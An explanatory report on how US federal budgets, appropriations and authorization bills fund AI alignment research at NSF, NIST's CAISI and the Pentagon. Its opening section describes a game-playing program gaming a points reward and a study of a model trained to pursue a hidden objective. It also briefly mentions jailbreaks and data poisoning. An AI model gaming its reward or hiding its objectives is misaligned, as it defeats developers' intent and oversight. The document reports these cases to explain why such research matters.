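# Federal Funding for AI Alignment Research in the United States Budget Process

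## Alignment research and the yearly federal budget

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Companies and charities pay for much of it. The United States government pays for some, mostly through grants to universities and the budgets of its own laboratories. Congress decides each year how much money the agencies that fund this work will have. It does so in twelve spending bills, which in recent years have become law months late. Fiscal year 2027 (FY2027) began on 1 October 2026, and none of its twelve bills had become law by the end of November.

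### What the term covers

OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, and the result was a simple case of misalignment. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described it in 2016. The aim of the game is to finish ahead of the other boats, but the trainers rewarded the program for points, which players score by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but on average it outscored human players by about 20 percent. The program had not malfunctioned, but the reward was a poor stand-in for what the trainers wanted.

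Detecting such a mismatch is harder in a system that writes essays and computer code, and requires its own methods. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams that did not know the objective to find it. The three teams that succeeded searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used interpretability, which means explaining a model's behavior by examining its internal workings. The team that failed could only send the model questions and had no access to its internal parameters or training data.

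AI risk mitigation research is a wider category than alignment research. It also includes robustness (whether a system holds up under strange or hostile inputs), security, testing and the prevention of misuse. For instance, stopping a thief from copying a model's files is security work that reduces risk without changing the model's goals. General AI research is much larger still, and most of it aims to make systems more capable or put them to use. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed science, as Kovac reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026), while its senior science adviser told lawmakers that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The pledge is for using AI in research, and budget headlines that mention AI usually concern money of this kind.

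The three headings overlap. A tool that exposes a model's hidden objective may also help a developer fix an ordinary product fault, and a grant for more reliable machine learning could count under any of them. Any total for federal alignment spending therefore depends heavily on what the person counting includes.

### The agencies and the two kinds of law

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The National Science Foundation (NSF) makes grants. *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), a report by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes NSF as a primary source of federal support for university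 research outside medicine. The Defense Department funds research through bodies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and the Energy Department runs national laboratories with some of the world's largest scientific supercomputers.

Officials at these agencies seldom write "alignment" in budget documents. They write about trustworthy AI, interpretability, robustness, testing and standards instead, probably for several reasons. Congress gives out money by account, and the accounts are broad. The largest of NSF's six, Research and Related Activities, pays for both polar science and computer science. Below that level, NSF sorts its spending by directorate and by a few agency-wide themes. The themes in the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) include "Artificial Intelligence" and "Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace", and an alignment grant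 could sit under either. NIST's job is measurement, so its staff describe their AI work as measurement. The removal of "safety" from CAISI's name suggests that politics also plays a part. And "alignment" already has another meaning in government prose, usually a program's fit with an administration's priorities, so a text search for the word will tend to find that use.

Congress acts on these agencies through two kinds of law. An authorization creates or continues a program and may recommend a sum for it, but normally provides no money. An appropriation lets an agency commit federal money for a stated purpose and period. Congress can appropriate much less than it authorized. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for NSF in FY2024, but Congress appropriated $9.06 billion. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which passes every year and often contains AI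 provisions, sets defense policy and authorizes programs, but the Pentagon needs a separate spending bill to pay for them.

Different committees write authorization and appropriations laws. The House science committee can authorize an alignment program at NSF but cannot fund it, while the appropriators can fund one under NSF's existing authority. The appropriators therefore matter most to anyone seeking funding in a particular year.

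### From agency proposal to signature

Work on a budget starts about a year and a half before the fiscal year does, which for FY2027 meant the spring of 2025. An agency's program offices make their case to its leaders, and around September the agency sends its proposal to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the President's budget. OMB replies in late autumn with its own figures, a step called passback, and agencies can appeal. A proposed alignment program can be dropped at this stage without anyone outside the executive branch learning of it.

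The President's budget request is due to Congress by the first Monday in February but is often late. NSF's part of the FY2027 request, for example, is dated 3 April 2026. The request has no legal force, but it has influence because it sets the terms of debate and shows Congress how the administration would spend the money.

Congress next needs an overall spending limit. It can set one in a budget resolution, in a law that caps spending or in a deal among party leaders. When none of these exists, the chairs of the two appropriations committees set their own totals. Agreeing on a limit can take a long time. In late November 2026, nearly two months into the fiscal year, the two parties' totals for defense and other spending were still "hundreds of billions of dollars" apart, according to the law firm Steptoe in *The Topline* (2026).

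Each appropriations committee divides its total among twelve subcommittees, one for each yearly bill. The subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies writes the CJS bill, which funds NIST and NSF. The Defense bill funds defense research, and the Energy and Water Development bill funds the Energy Department's laboratories. Federal support for alignment research therefore depends on three subcommittees in each chamber, with different members, staff and practices.

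The subcommittees hold hearings, collect requests from other members and draft their bills. The subcommittee and then the full committee each hold a markup, where members debate the draft, vote on amendments and send the bill on. The committee also issues a report with instructions for agencies on how to use the money. Each chamber should then vote on the bill, but the Senate needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate, so the minority party has a say there that it lacks in the House.

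Negotiators from the two chambers then agree on a single text. In recent years, senior appropriators have usually done this in private and combined several bills into one package. Both chambers vote on the package, and the President signs or vetoes it.

### Competition inside one bill

Because Congress divides the money among subcommittees, a small AI program competes with programs unrelated to AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for everything in the bill, and describes the committee's task as balancing the "competing priorities" of law enforcement, national security, economic development, research and space exploration. If appropriators wanted to give CAISI another $10 million to test AI models, about one eight-thousandth of the bill, they would have to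 take it from something else in the bill. Savings in the Defense bill could not pay for it unless the committee changed how it divides money among the twelve subcommittees.

Some of the competitors for funding have very strong claims. The Constitution requires a census every ten years, and the cost of the 2030 count is rising as it approaches. A summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.9 billion for the Census Bureau, up from $1.49 billion in FY2026. The FBI's funding would rise from $10.6 billion to $11.5 billion, and that of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, from $235 million to $414 million. Those three increases total about $1.5 billion, more than the $1.1 billion the summary lists for all of NIST.

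A program's small size can help it, because a subcommittee chair can find $10 million by trimming larger accounts, and few colleagues will fight over it. The program competes mostly with other small requests, many of them from members whose requests would benefit a laboratory or police department in their home state or district.

A larger total for an agency does not guarantee more money for alignment research. If Congress raises NSF's research account without naming a purpose, NSF decides how to divide the increase among biology, engineering, computing and other fields. An advocate for alignment research still has an indirect interest in NSF's total, since an agency with a shrinking budget rarely starts new programs.

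### What a stopgap does to a new program

When regular spending bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies near the previous year's level until a set date. Without one, agencies that depend on the missing bills have to suspend most of their work. A stopgap spares existing programs that disruption but is bad for new ones, which have no funding from the previous year to continue. The standard text of these laws also bars agencies from starting activities that had no money the year before.

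Congress can get around this by making an exception, which budget officials call an anomaly. Akin, another law firm, explained in *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) that anomalies keep a stopgap from simply copying last year's spending. In late November 2026, OMB sent Congress a list of anomalies it wanted in the next stopgap, including $2 billion more for NASA's Artemis moon program, $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense system and more than $20 billion for submarines. A new AI testing program costing a few million dollars could in principle join such a list. But the administration proposes the list, and it has good reason to save its requests for programs that would fail without an anomaly.

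Despite the bar on new activities during a stopgap, NSF can generally make new grants under a program that already has money. A professor's first alignment grant may therefore go ahead, while a new alignment program cannot. This is one reason for advocates to prefer a broader existing program, even where a dedicated one would serve the field better.

Stopgap funding sometimes lasts all year. Congress never finished its regular bills for FY2025, and in March 2025 it passed a full-year continuing resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) records that most accounts in the CJS bill stayed at their FY2024 level. NSF's total was $9.06 billion in both years, but NIST's main research account lost $223 million, about a fifth, because Congress removed the money that had gone to members' local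 projects the year before. Anyone who had spent 2024 asking appropriators for a new research program had to start again.

A stopgap can also protect an agency when the President or one chamber wants a deep cut, because another few months at last year's funding level may be the best result available. NSF has been in that position for two years in a row.

### NSF in FY2026 and FY2027

For FY2026 the administration requested $3.90 billion for NSF, about 57 percent less than in FY2025, with nothing for the agency's STEM Education account. Appropriators in both chambers, then under Republican control, proposed far more. The American Educational Research Association's *Congress Moves Forward on FY 2026 NSF Funding Proposals* (2025) put the House bill at $7 billion and the Senate bill at $9 billion.

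The fiscal year began on 1 October 2025 without a funding agreement, which led to a 43-day shutdown, the longest in the country's history. The stopgap that ended it ran to 30 January 2026, according to the American Ceramic Society, which tracks science budgets for its members. In early January negotiators released a package of three bills, including CJS. They rejected the deep cuts but still reduced funding for many science agencies, according to Zhang's *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* (2026). The House passed the package on 8 January and the Senate on 15 January, according to Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026). The President signed it on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year.

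NSF received $8.75 billion, which was $310 million, or about 3 percent, less than in FY2025. According to account figures from the Congressional Research Service, Congress kept Research and Related Activities, the account most likely to fund an alignment grant, at $7,176.5 million, before inflation. STEM education lost about $234 million. The agency's operations account, which pays the staff who manage grants, lost $93 million, leaving it with the $355 million the administration had requested. An increase for large facilities offset a small part of these cuts.

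The FY2027 cycle has repeated much of this.

| Stage | FY2026 | FY2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous year's appropriation | $9.06 billion | $8.75 billion |
| President's request | $3.90 billion (57 percent lower) | $3.96 billion (55 percent lower) |
| House committee bill | $7 billion | $7 billion (13 May 2026) |
| Senate committee | $9 billion (bill of 17 July 2025) | $8.8 billion (draft of 12 November 2026) |
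| Final law | $8.75 billion (23 January 2026) | None as of 3 December 2026 |

The House committee approved its FY2027 bill by 32 votes to 28. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) gives the reduction for NSF as both $1.5 billion and 20 percent. The percentage is correct, but the cut from $8.75 billion to $7 billion is $1.75 billion. The bill would also move STEM education into the research account, where any education programs NSF kept would draw on the same money as everything else, making the effect on research funding harder to determine.

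The Senate's figure came six months later, on 12 November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of five bills, including CJS. McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) describes the committee's proposal for NSF as a modest increase. The published figure of $8.8 billion is rounded, so the increase is at most about $100 million.

The Senate text has less authority than a committee bill. Its title page describes it as a draft for the committee and its staff "in preparation for markup", and Akin judges in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) that the committee will almost certainly never hold that markup. The text is best read as the Senate Republicans' opening position in a negotiation.

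In FY2026, the final science figures were closer to the Senate's than to the House's, as Scientific American noted. NSF received $250 million less than the Senate had proposed and $1.75 billion more than the House had. A split in the same proportion would give NSF just under $8.6 billion in FY2027, though one year is weak evidence for a pattern, particularly with an election in between. A full-year stopgap would provide about $8.75 billion and the Senate draft $8.8 billion, so all three figures are within about $250 million of each other. The President's request is the outlier, and Congress has already rejected a nearly identical one. The amount Congress will appropriate for NSF looks less uncertain than when it will do so, though NSF might not spend the full amount.

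The date is very uncertain. Congress passed a stopgap before the fiscal year began, and the President signed it on 2 September 2026, funding the government to 11 December. By 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve regular appropriations bills and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Another lapse in funding would be the third of 2026, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026).

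Almost nobody in the talks expects all twelve bills to pass in December. Negotiators disagree over how long the next stopgap should last and what should be attached to it. The White House prepared its list of exceptions for a stopgap running to 31 March 2027. On 2 December the talks were centering on a package of about three months, into late March, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits*. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, still wanted funding through 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Rosa DeLauro, the committee's senior Democrat, preferred February. The main obstacle is that many Democrats want the bill to restrict spending on offensive military operations against Iran, an issue unrelated to research.

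On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took a procedural step toward a single bill combining the stopgap with the NDAA and other year-end business. He said the text could appear over the following weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026), but negotiators had no agreement that day. If the plan holds, one vote could authorize new AI work at the Pentagon and, through the stopgap, postpone the money for it.

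### After 3 January 2027

The Congress that takes office on 3 January 2027 will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not become law expire with the old Congress, so the House committee's $7 billion and the Senate draft will both lapse. Appropriators will need new texts, though they can reuse the old ones.

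The House figure for NSF is the most likely to change. It came from a bill that Republicans wrote without Democrats, and DeLauro, who is in line to chair the committee, said in September that eleven of the twelve House committee bills were "deeply flawed". Patty Murray, who is set to lead the Senate committee, has pushed for a short stopgap so that the new majority can write the final FY2027 bills. If both chambers then start near or above last year's level, a cut of a fifth seems very unlikely. But the old Senate was already close to level funding, so NSF might get only slightly more than the outgoing Congress would have given it.

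The conditions on the money may change more than the amount does. DeLauro has insisted that a final agreement block a proposed White House rule that, she says, would give political appointees much more control over federal spending. Akin expects her and Murray to also seek limits on attempts to cancel money late in the fiscal year. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to lead the House science committee, has named AI among her legislative priorities and wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Tighter instructions would make alignment programs that Congress names safer, but they might remove the discretion that has let agencies keep other alignment work going.

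The new majority will also be four votes short of the 60 it needs in the Senate, and a Republican President will have to sign whatever passes. More than 100 new members will be learning the process while their leaders try to finish the FY2027 bills and begin those for FY2028. The President's FY2028 request is due in February, and congressional offices normally collect funding requests for the new bills in late winter and early spring. If a stopgap runs to the end of March, half of FY2027 would be over before its regular bills became law, and an office that wanted a new alignment program might have to pursue it in both budgets at once.

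## How laws and White House plans set research priorities

Authorizing committees cannot fund alignment research, but they shape how agencies use their funding. The laws they draft can create an office or define its work, recommend a yearly sum, reserve part of a larger program for one purpose, or order an agency to write a plan. The White House can also publish priorities and tell agencies to follow them, though the next President can withdraw them on the first day in office.

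The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023. The Act also recommended annual funding for AI work at NIST and NSF and required a national AI research plan with regular updates. Agencies must carry out the duties a law assigns them, at least if they can fund them.

### Authorized sums after the CHIPS and Science Act

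The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 both appropriated and authorized money. It appropriated $52.7 billion for semiconductors, which agencies could plan on without waiting for a yearly spending bill. It also authorized about $81 billion for NSF over five years, but that money depended on yearly spending bills.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for NSF | Appropriated | Appropriated as a share of authorized |
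|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 83 percent |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.06 billion | 58 percent |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.06 billion | 54 percent |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | 49 percent |
| 2027 | $18.9 billion | None as of 3 December 2026 | |

Over the first four years, Congress appropriated about $25 billion less than it had authorized. About $1 billion of the first year's money, for FY2023, was a one-time supplement, so regular funding that year was lower than the total suggests. A 2023 deal on the federal debt limit then capped spending for two years, and appropriators had to fit NSF under the cap along with everything else. Members who voted for the higher figures in 2022 did not have to identify cuts to pay for them.

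The act still changed NSF by giving a basis in law to a directorate the agency had set up a few months earlier to turn research into usable technology. It also named AI among the directorate's fields. But the directorate's money had to come from a total NSF budget that was falling. An alignment program authorized in the same way would probably face the same problem, so its advocates should treat the authorized sum as the most they can reasonably ask appropriators for.

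### Five percent of the genome budget

A reserved share avoids part of this problem. Appropriators can ignore a recommended sum, but if a law requires an agency to spend 5 percent of a program's money on a subject, the requirement applies to whatever amount they provide.

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003 and sequenced nearly all human DNA, reserved part of its budget for studying the ethical and social consequences of its work. James Watson told reporters that the genome program at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) should fund such research when he took charge of it in 1988. NIH set aside 3 percent at first and later 5 percent. The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 made the practice law, requiring "not less than 5 percent" for research on ethical and legal issues. The director could spend less only by certifying to Congress that too few proposals had passed the usual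 scientific review. In FY2003, when the genome institute's budget was about $465 million, the share was roughly $23 million.

The money paid for studies of how people understood carrier tests for cystic fibrosis, for legal analysis of genetic privacy, and for advisory groups that wrote recommendations. One of these groups advised in 1993 that health coverage should not depend on genetic information, and in 1995 it helped publish more detailed proposals on insurance discrimination. In 1996 Congress barred group health plans from treating a genetic predisposition as a pre-existing condition. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 extended protection to individual health insurance and employment.

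It is hard to say how much credit the program deserves for those laws. Patient groups also campaigned for them, and the 2008 act, which does not cover life or disability insurance, passed thirteen years after its first version was introduced in the House. In 1992 a House oversight committee called for an independent body to review genetic policy, arguing that a grant program had no reliable way to turn its findings into law. I think there is a stronger case that the program created a research field, with its own scholars and steady grants, where there had been very little.

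A similar rule for AI, applied to the $5 billion that the White House pledged in July 2026 for AI in science, would set aside 5 percent, or $250 million. Deciding what qualified would be harder than it was for the genome project, because a biologist could not plausibly describe DNA sequencing as legal research, but an engineer making a model more reliable could describe that work as either alignment or product development. Without a tight definition, agencies could meet the target by relabeling existing grants. A young field may also receive money before it has enough good proposals, a problem that the waiver in the 1993 law addressed.

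### The proposal to write CAISI into law

The main texts of current bills do not reserve a share of federal AI spending for alignment. The most advanced proposal would establish CAISI permanently in law. The executive branch created the center and can therefore rename or close it without asking Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, said in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency and that the work needed continuity, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), agreed but wanted the center to focus on standards.

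The House Science Committee had already approved a bill in September 2024 for a center to lead in evaluating "the robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from FY2027 to FY2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also have directed NIST, NSF and the Energy Department to set up a testbed program where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together. NIST and NSF would have offered grants and prizes. The draft would also have made permanent the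 National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers computing power and data.

The draft ran to 269 pages and, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors split it into eleven bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The part on CAISI became H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on 18 June with one Democrat and three other Republicans. Its stated purpose is nearly word for word that of the 2024 bill but omits the phrase about robustness, resilience and safety.

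The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) also reduced the funding. It authorized $20 million a year for FY2027 through FY2032, a total of $120 million over six years, while the draft had proposed $300 million over three. Congress had provided up to $10 million for FY2026.

At the committee's markup on 25 June, Obernolte offered an amendment to restore the $100 million. He called $20 million "insufficient" for the bill's duties but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The chair, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but said the committee should authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He was probably thinking of members outside the committee who would object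 to a fivefold increase. Obernolte also withdrew a second amendment, which would have lifted a limit of 15 on the technical experts CAISI could hire outside normal federal pay rules.

The committee then approved the bill 29 to 0. Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, said at the markup that she would have supported the $100 million. In July Kratsios told the committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", and explained that people who can test advanced models can easily earn more at private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The figure stayed at $20 million, although the bill's sponsor, the committee's leaders in both parties and the White House science adviser all favored more money.

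The difference between a $20 million and a $100 million authorization matters even though neither is an appropriation. NSF got 49 percent of its authorized amount in FY2026. If appropriators gave CAISI the same share, a $20 million authorization would yield $9.8 million, about what the center already has, and a $100 million authorization would yield $49 million. A small office may do better or worse than a large agency, but appropriators who wanted to raise CAISI's budget substantially would find it awkward to exceed a $20 million authorization.

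By 17 September none of the package's bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte said then that they could be combined into one bill for a vote in December. In late November House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress begins, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The article gives CAISI's funding as $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, which is the figure in the June draft. Either the article was describing the older text or the sponsors plan to restore that figure.

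The bill will expire, as the 2024 one did, unless both the House and Senate act by 3 January. The new House would start with little disagreement, since Lofgren is in line to chair the committee and has already backed the larger sum. The partnership behind the draft is less secure. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was reworking the partners' separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, in November and might advance it without Obernolte. That bill regulates companies and does not fund research, but a fight over it, and over whether federal law should override state AI laws, could delay the CAISI bill, which had no opponents in committee. There are also rival proposals, including the American Leadership in AI Act, which has its own section establishing the center.

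### Which of CAISI's duties would be research

Much of H.R. 9363 concerns testing and coordination. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with companies to evaluate their systems for risks such as cyberattacks and assistance with chemical or biological weapons. It would also compare American models with those of foreign adversaries, consult other agencies and assess whether companies adopt voluntary standards. This work needs skilled researchers, but most of it would apply known tests to particular models and might not produce new methods.

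The clearest research duty is in a subsection about which AI systems the center should cover. To define those systems, CAISI would have to run "a program of measurement research" on what AI systems can do, where they fail, and how both change over time. A second duty is to help NIST's laboratories develop standards for measuring and improving security and reliability, in areas that include robustness and interpretability. Such standards are hard to write without research because there is no settled way to measure whether an explanation of a model's behavior is right.

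Amendments at the markup moved the bill somewhat closer to alignment, according to the House Science Committee. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, added explainability and interpretability research. Bill Foster of Illinois added standards for agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions with little supervision. George Whitesides of California added a requirement to assess trends in AI systems that conduct AI research on their own. This is more monitoring than research, but it covers a development that many alignment researchers consider especially dangerous. Whitesides has since become co-chair of a new House AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members.

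The threats listed in the bill all concern security: tampering, data leaks, model theft and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The list does not include the possibility that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The director could study that under broader language elsewhere in the bill, but a director with no interest in alignment could comply with the law while doing very little alignment research.

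Two other features limit the bill's value to outside researchers. The substitute creates no grant program, so most of the money would probably pay for staff and testing inside NIST. CAISI also could not publish information a company shared with it unless the company agreed. Companies may refuse to hand over their models without that promise, but a university group might never learn what CAISI found. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the June draft would also have had CAISI certify the private auditors who check AI companies' compliance. Without enough staff, a center with that duty could easily spend more time certifying auditors than doing research.

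Some of the other bills approved that day may do as much for alignment researchers. The CREATE AI Act, also approved 29 to 0, would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. Obernolte argued that without it, advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Professors need a lot of computing power to run interpretability experiments on large models, so a shared federal supply would help even if the law never mentioned such work. Another bill would create a voluntary program and national database for reporting AI flaws, which could give researchers real failures to study.

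### Why AI provisions end up in the defense bill

Very few AI bills become law on their own. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has happened through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The NDAA has passed every year for more than six decades, and members of both parties want it to pass, so a provision that gets into the final text is nearly certain to be enacted. The National AI Initiative Act, which covers civilian research, passed as part of the NDAA for FY2021.

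Negotiators usually keep a provision only if it will not endanger the bill. MeriTalk reported that in December 2025 they left out a proposal to override state AI laws, which President Trump and senior Republicans supported, but kept other AI amendments. A modest research requirement is much more likely to meet that standard.

The FY2026 act has several sections on the security of AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1512, which requires a Pentagon-wide policy against threats such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. Section 1513 mandates security requirements for procurement contracts. Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign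 governments. All three could create demand for security research, but they mostly require officials to produce policies and guidance.

Other sections come closer to alignment. Section 1533 sets up a team to write a framework for assessing the department's AI models, with testing procedures and performance standards. Section 6603 requires intelligence agencies to set testing standards that cover safety and trustworthiness, among other qualities. In *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Tech Policy Press called the intelligence sections "threadbare" compared with guidance the Biden White House issued in 2024.

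Section 1535, the most forward-looking provision, creates a committee of senior defense officials to forecast AI development, including artificial general intelligence, and to write policies for reducing the risks. Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that could do most of the thinking work people do now. The section drew on provisions in both the House and Senate bills, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by ARI, an advocacy group that says it helped shape both. The committee is also supposed to identify what resources the department needs, so it could recommend alignment research, although the law does not require this.

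Of the act's prominent AI sections, only Section 224 is plainly about research. It directs the defense secretary to establish one or more institutes for AI research and development in national security, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. An institute could study alignment, but that work would compete for resources with work on military uses of AI.

The Pentagon's attitude may matter more than the wording of these sections. Its AI Acceleration Strategy says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and creates a board to remove barriers to faster adoption. Kraus expects that the assessment framework may emphasize safety less than the statute suggests. The department is more willing to act on cybersecurity, where its leaders and Congress seem to agree.

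### The defense bill for FY2027

Congress has not finished the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate had only a committee bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In mid-November the two chambers had not agreed on a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain.

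The early House text has more about using AI than about studying its risks. A subcommittee draft that the House Armed Services Committee published includes a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and an update to the policy on autonomous systems. Judging by their titles, neither section appears to fund alignment research, though the policy update could set testing requirements. The bill that passed the House may differ from this draft, and negotiators could still add or drop sections.

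A more promising provision in the House's separate intelligence bill would expand the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and improve the sharing of information about AI threats and safety across the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. The bill would also greatly increase spending on access to advanced models for intelligence work. Congress often attaches the intelligence bill to the NDAA, as it did for FY2026. The FY2025 act already gave the center a basis in law, so only the expansion would be new.

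In late November, most of the attention in the NDAA debate went to computer chips. House leaders of both parties supported adding restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. A small research provision could also get into the final text, particularly if Senate leaders combine the NDAA with other year-end bills. Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle the NDAA and defense spending together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. A new defense research program would then avoid the usual wait for money.

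### White House plans

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which has a section on interpretability, control and robustness. According to the section, developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes it hard to rely on models in defense and other work where lives are at stake. "Control" here means keeping a system within set limits even if its goals cannot be trusted.

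The plan recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) lead a technology program on the subject with CAISI and NSF, and that the next national AI research plan give it priority. It also recommends that several agencies work with universities on a hackathon where researchers would test AI systems for weaknesses. This is a fairly direct endorsement of alignment research for a government that seldom uses the word "alignment", but the section includes no funding amount or deadline.

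It is unclear how far the agencies have followed the plan's recommendation. DARPA had already run programs on explainable AI and on attacks that fool machine learning before the plan came out, so a DARPA project on robustness would not by itself show that the recommendation had worked. A funded joint program with CAISI and NSF would be better evidence. Some of the plan's narrower instructions were easier to carry out. For example, it told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which the center could do alone with its existing staff. By the end of November 2025, CAISI had published a comparison of DeepSeek with leading American systems.

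The Obama administration published the first national AI research plan in October 2016, with a passage on long-term AI safety and "value alignment". New editions followed in 2019 and 2023, the latter making the safety and security of AI systems one of its nine strategies. Alignment has been in national research plans for about ten years but has not had its own budget line. OSTP asked for public comments on a new edition in April 2025, and the Action Plan described it as forthcoming three months later. The earlier editions suggest that agencies may not spend more on interpretability even if the new one prioritizes it, as the Action Plan recommends.

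The yearly research priorities memo is tied more closely to the budget, because OMB and OSTP use it to tell agencies what to emphasize in their funding proposals. The FY2027 memo, dated 23 September 2025, placed AI in its first group of priorities. Most agencies had probably finished the first drafts of their proposals by then, though OMB could still apply the memo when it replied to them in the autumn.

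Under the cut that the FY2027 request proposed for NSF, a priority field could have received a larger share of the agency's budget and still lost money. The next test of White House support for CAISI is how much money the administration asks for in its FY2028 request.

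## How spending bills and committee reports name a purpose

Congress can fund CAISI without mentioning it in a law. The law gives NIST a research account of about a billion dollars, and a separate document specifies how much of that NIST should spend on AI. NIST must follow the law but has some choice about whether to follow the document. How secure funding for alignment research is therefore depends on which text includes the amount, and on a few short phrases.

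### Four places to put a number

The account total is a spending bill's broadest instruction. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House's CJS bill for FY2027, gives $1 billion to NIST's main research account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services, for "necessary expenses". Under that wording alone, NIST could spend the money on AI testing or on atomic clocks.

Appropriators can reserve part of an account for one purpose by writing a sum for it into the bill. For the International Trade Administration, both the House bill and the Senate draft require that "not less than $16,400,000" go to enforcing duties on unfairly cheap Chinese goods. They set the same minimum even though their amounts for the agency's account differ by $150 million. The bill's text also sets sums within NIST's manufacturing account, including $175 million for a program that advises small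 manufacturers. The administration wanted to give that program nothing, according to figures from House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The House bill's text for NIST's research account names no sum for AI or for CAISI.

A third option is a table in the report or explanatory statement that accompanies the bill. The table has the force of law if the bill provides that money "shall be for the purposes, and in the amounts" listed there. Otherwise, its figures are guidance. H.R. 8845 adopts a table this way for $274,567,600 of NIST's research money, all of it for projects that individual members requested, and bars NIST from moving that money to any other purpose.

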